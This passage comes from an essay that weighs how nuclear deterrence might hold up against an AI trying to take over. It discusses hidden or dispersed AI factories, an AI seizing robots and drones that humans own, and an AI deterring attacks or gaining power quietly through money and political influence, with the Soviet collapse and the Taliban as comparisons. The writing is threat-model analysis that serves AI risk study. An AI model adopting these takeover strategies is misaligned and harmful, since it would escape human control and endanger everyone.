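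Karnofsky also suggests an underground headquarters, which could be as hard to destroy as the deepest command bunkers. But unlike a command bunker, which mainly has to send a few orders, an underground factory would have to take in raw materials and send out machines through tunnels that an attacker could block.

Splitting the headquarters into several sites reduces the damage from any one discovery. Suppose a single large complex has a 50% chance of being discovered in a year, while ten workshops have a 10% chance each. The AI would lose everything if the complex were found, but on average it would lose only one of the ten workshops. However, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be just 35% (0.9^10), and investigators would learn what to look for from the first one they found. Ten workshops would also need ten sets of machines, so they would probably produce less for the same money.

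More troublingly, the AI might never need arms factories of its own. Cold Takes describes people manufacturing large numbers of robots without knowing that AI systems can take control of them. By then, AI might also be operating many military drones and aircraft for human owners. The AI's future army would be in other people's warehouses and air bases, where nobody would think of attacking it. Governments that realised the danger in time could disconnect the machines or withhold fuel and ammunition, but once the machines had turned on them, they would have to bomb their own bases.

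This reply weakens the trade-off more than any of the others but doesn't remove it. Once the fighting began, the AI would have to hold places where it could supply and repair its machines, and those places would be visible from the first day of the war.

Finally, Karnofsky suggests that the AI might deter attacks on its headquarters. He adds that the danger might stay ambiguous. People could see the AI gathering resources and behaving unethically without knowing that it planned to overthrow them, and governments seldom start a war over something so uncertain.

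An AI that got this far would be in much the same position as a nuclear-armed state. It would have territory, factories and forces that others could destroy, and a way to punish anyone who tried, so people and the AI might deter each other. To defeat humanity, the AI would have to accept the loss of its headquarters or find a way to stop the missiles, and the arguments about submarines, bunkers and interceptors would apply to it too. But it would have less to lose than a state, because its hidden copies would still exist after the headquarters was gone. With the table's *L* of 200 and a 0.8 chance of success, it would need to keep *r* below 0.4, and it might manage that through fear alone.

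### What nuclear weapons have failed to prevent

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads that no enemy had disabled. Its leaders faced independence movements, a failing economy and rivals within their own government, and could hardly have threatened any of these with nuclear weapons without threatening their own country. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the American economic advantage contributed to the collapse by sustaining an arms race the Soviet Union couldn't afford. Historians disagree about how much this mattered compared with nationalism and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms.

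An AI that gained power through money, jobs and political influence could similarly leave a nuclear-armed state with nobody suitable to threaten. By the time the state's leaders understood what had happened, the AI might be running their own ministries and power stations.

But the end of the Soviet Union was fairly easy for most of its officials to accept. Many expected to keep their jobs in one of the new states, and some leaders of the republics became presidents of independent countries. Nobody was trying to kill the population. An AI takeover would go as quietly only if the people in charge of nuclear weapons expected to be safe afterwards, so an AI would have good reason to promise them safety. Russia also kept most of the Soviet nuclear weapons and took over the rest from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, so an AI that brought down a government this way would still have to deal with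 whoever inherited its arsenal.

Insurgencies are a closer comparison to a scattered enemy. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States lost its wars in Vietnam and against the Taliban despite overwhelming technological superiority. His point was that better technology doesn't always bring political control, but the two defeats also show how little use a nuclear arsenal can be against a determined opponent.

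Vietnam is a poor example of an enemy without targets, because North Vietnam had a capital, ports and industry that American nuclear weapons could have destroyed. The United States held back for other reasons, including the risk of a wider war with China or the Soviet Union and the war's limited importance to its own survival. A government facing an AI that meant to kill or enslave everyone would have much less reason to hold back.

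The Taliban fit the comparison better because they fought in both ways. In 2001 they governed Afghanistan from known places, and they lost power within about two months of the first American attacks. For most of the next 20 years they fought as scattered insurgents. The United States could not eliminate them, but they couldn't take and hold Kabul until August 2021, when the American withdrawal was almost complete.

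The Taliban survived by scattering until foreign forces left Afghanistan. An AI trying to overpower everyone on Earth couldn't win by waiting, because people would have nowhere else to go. It would have to build up enough strength to defeat people where they live, or get that strength from machines people had already built and trusted.
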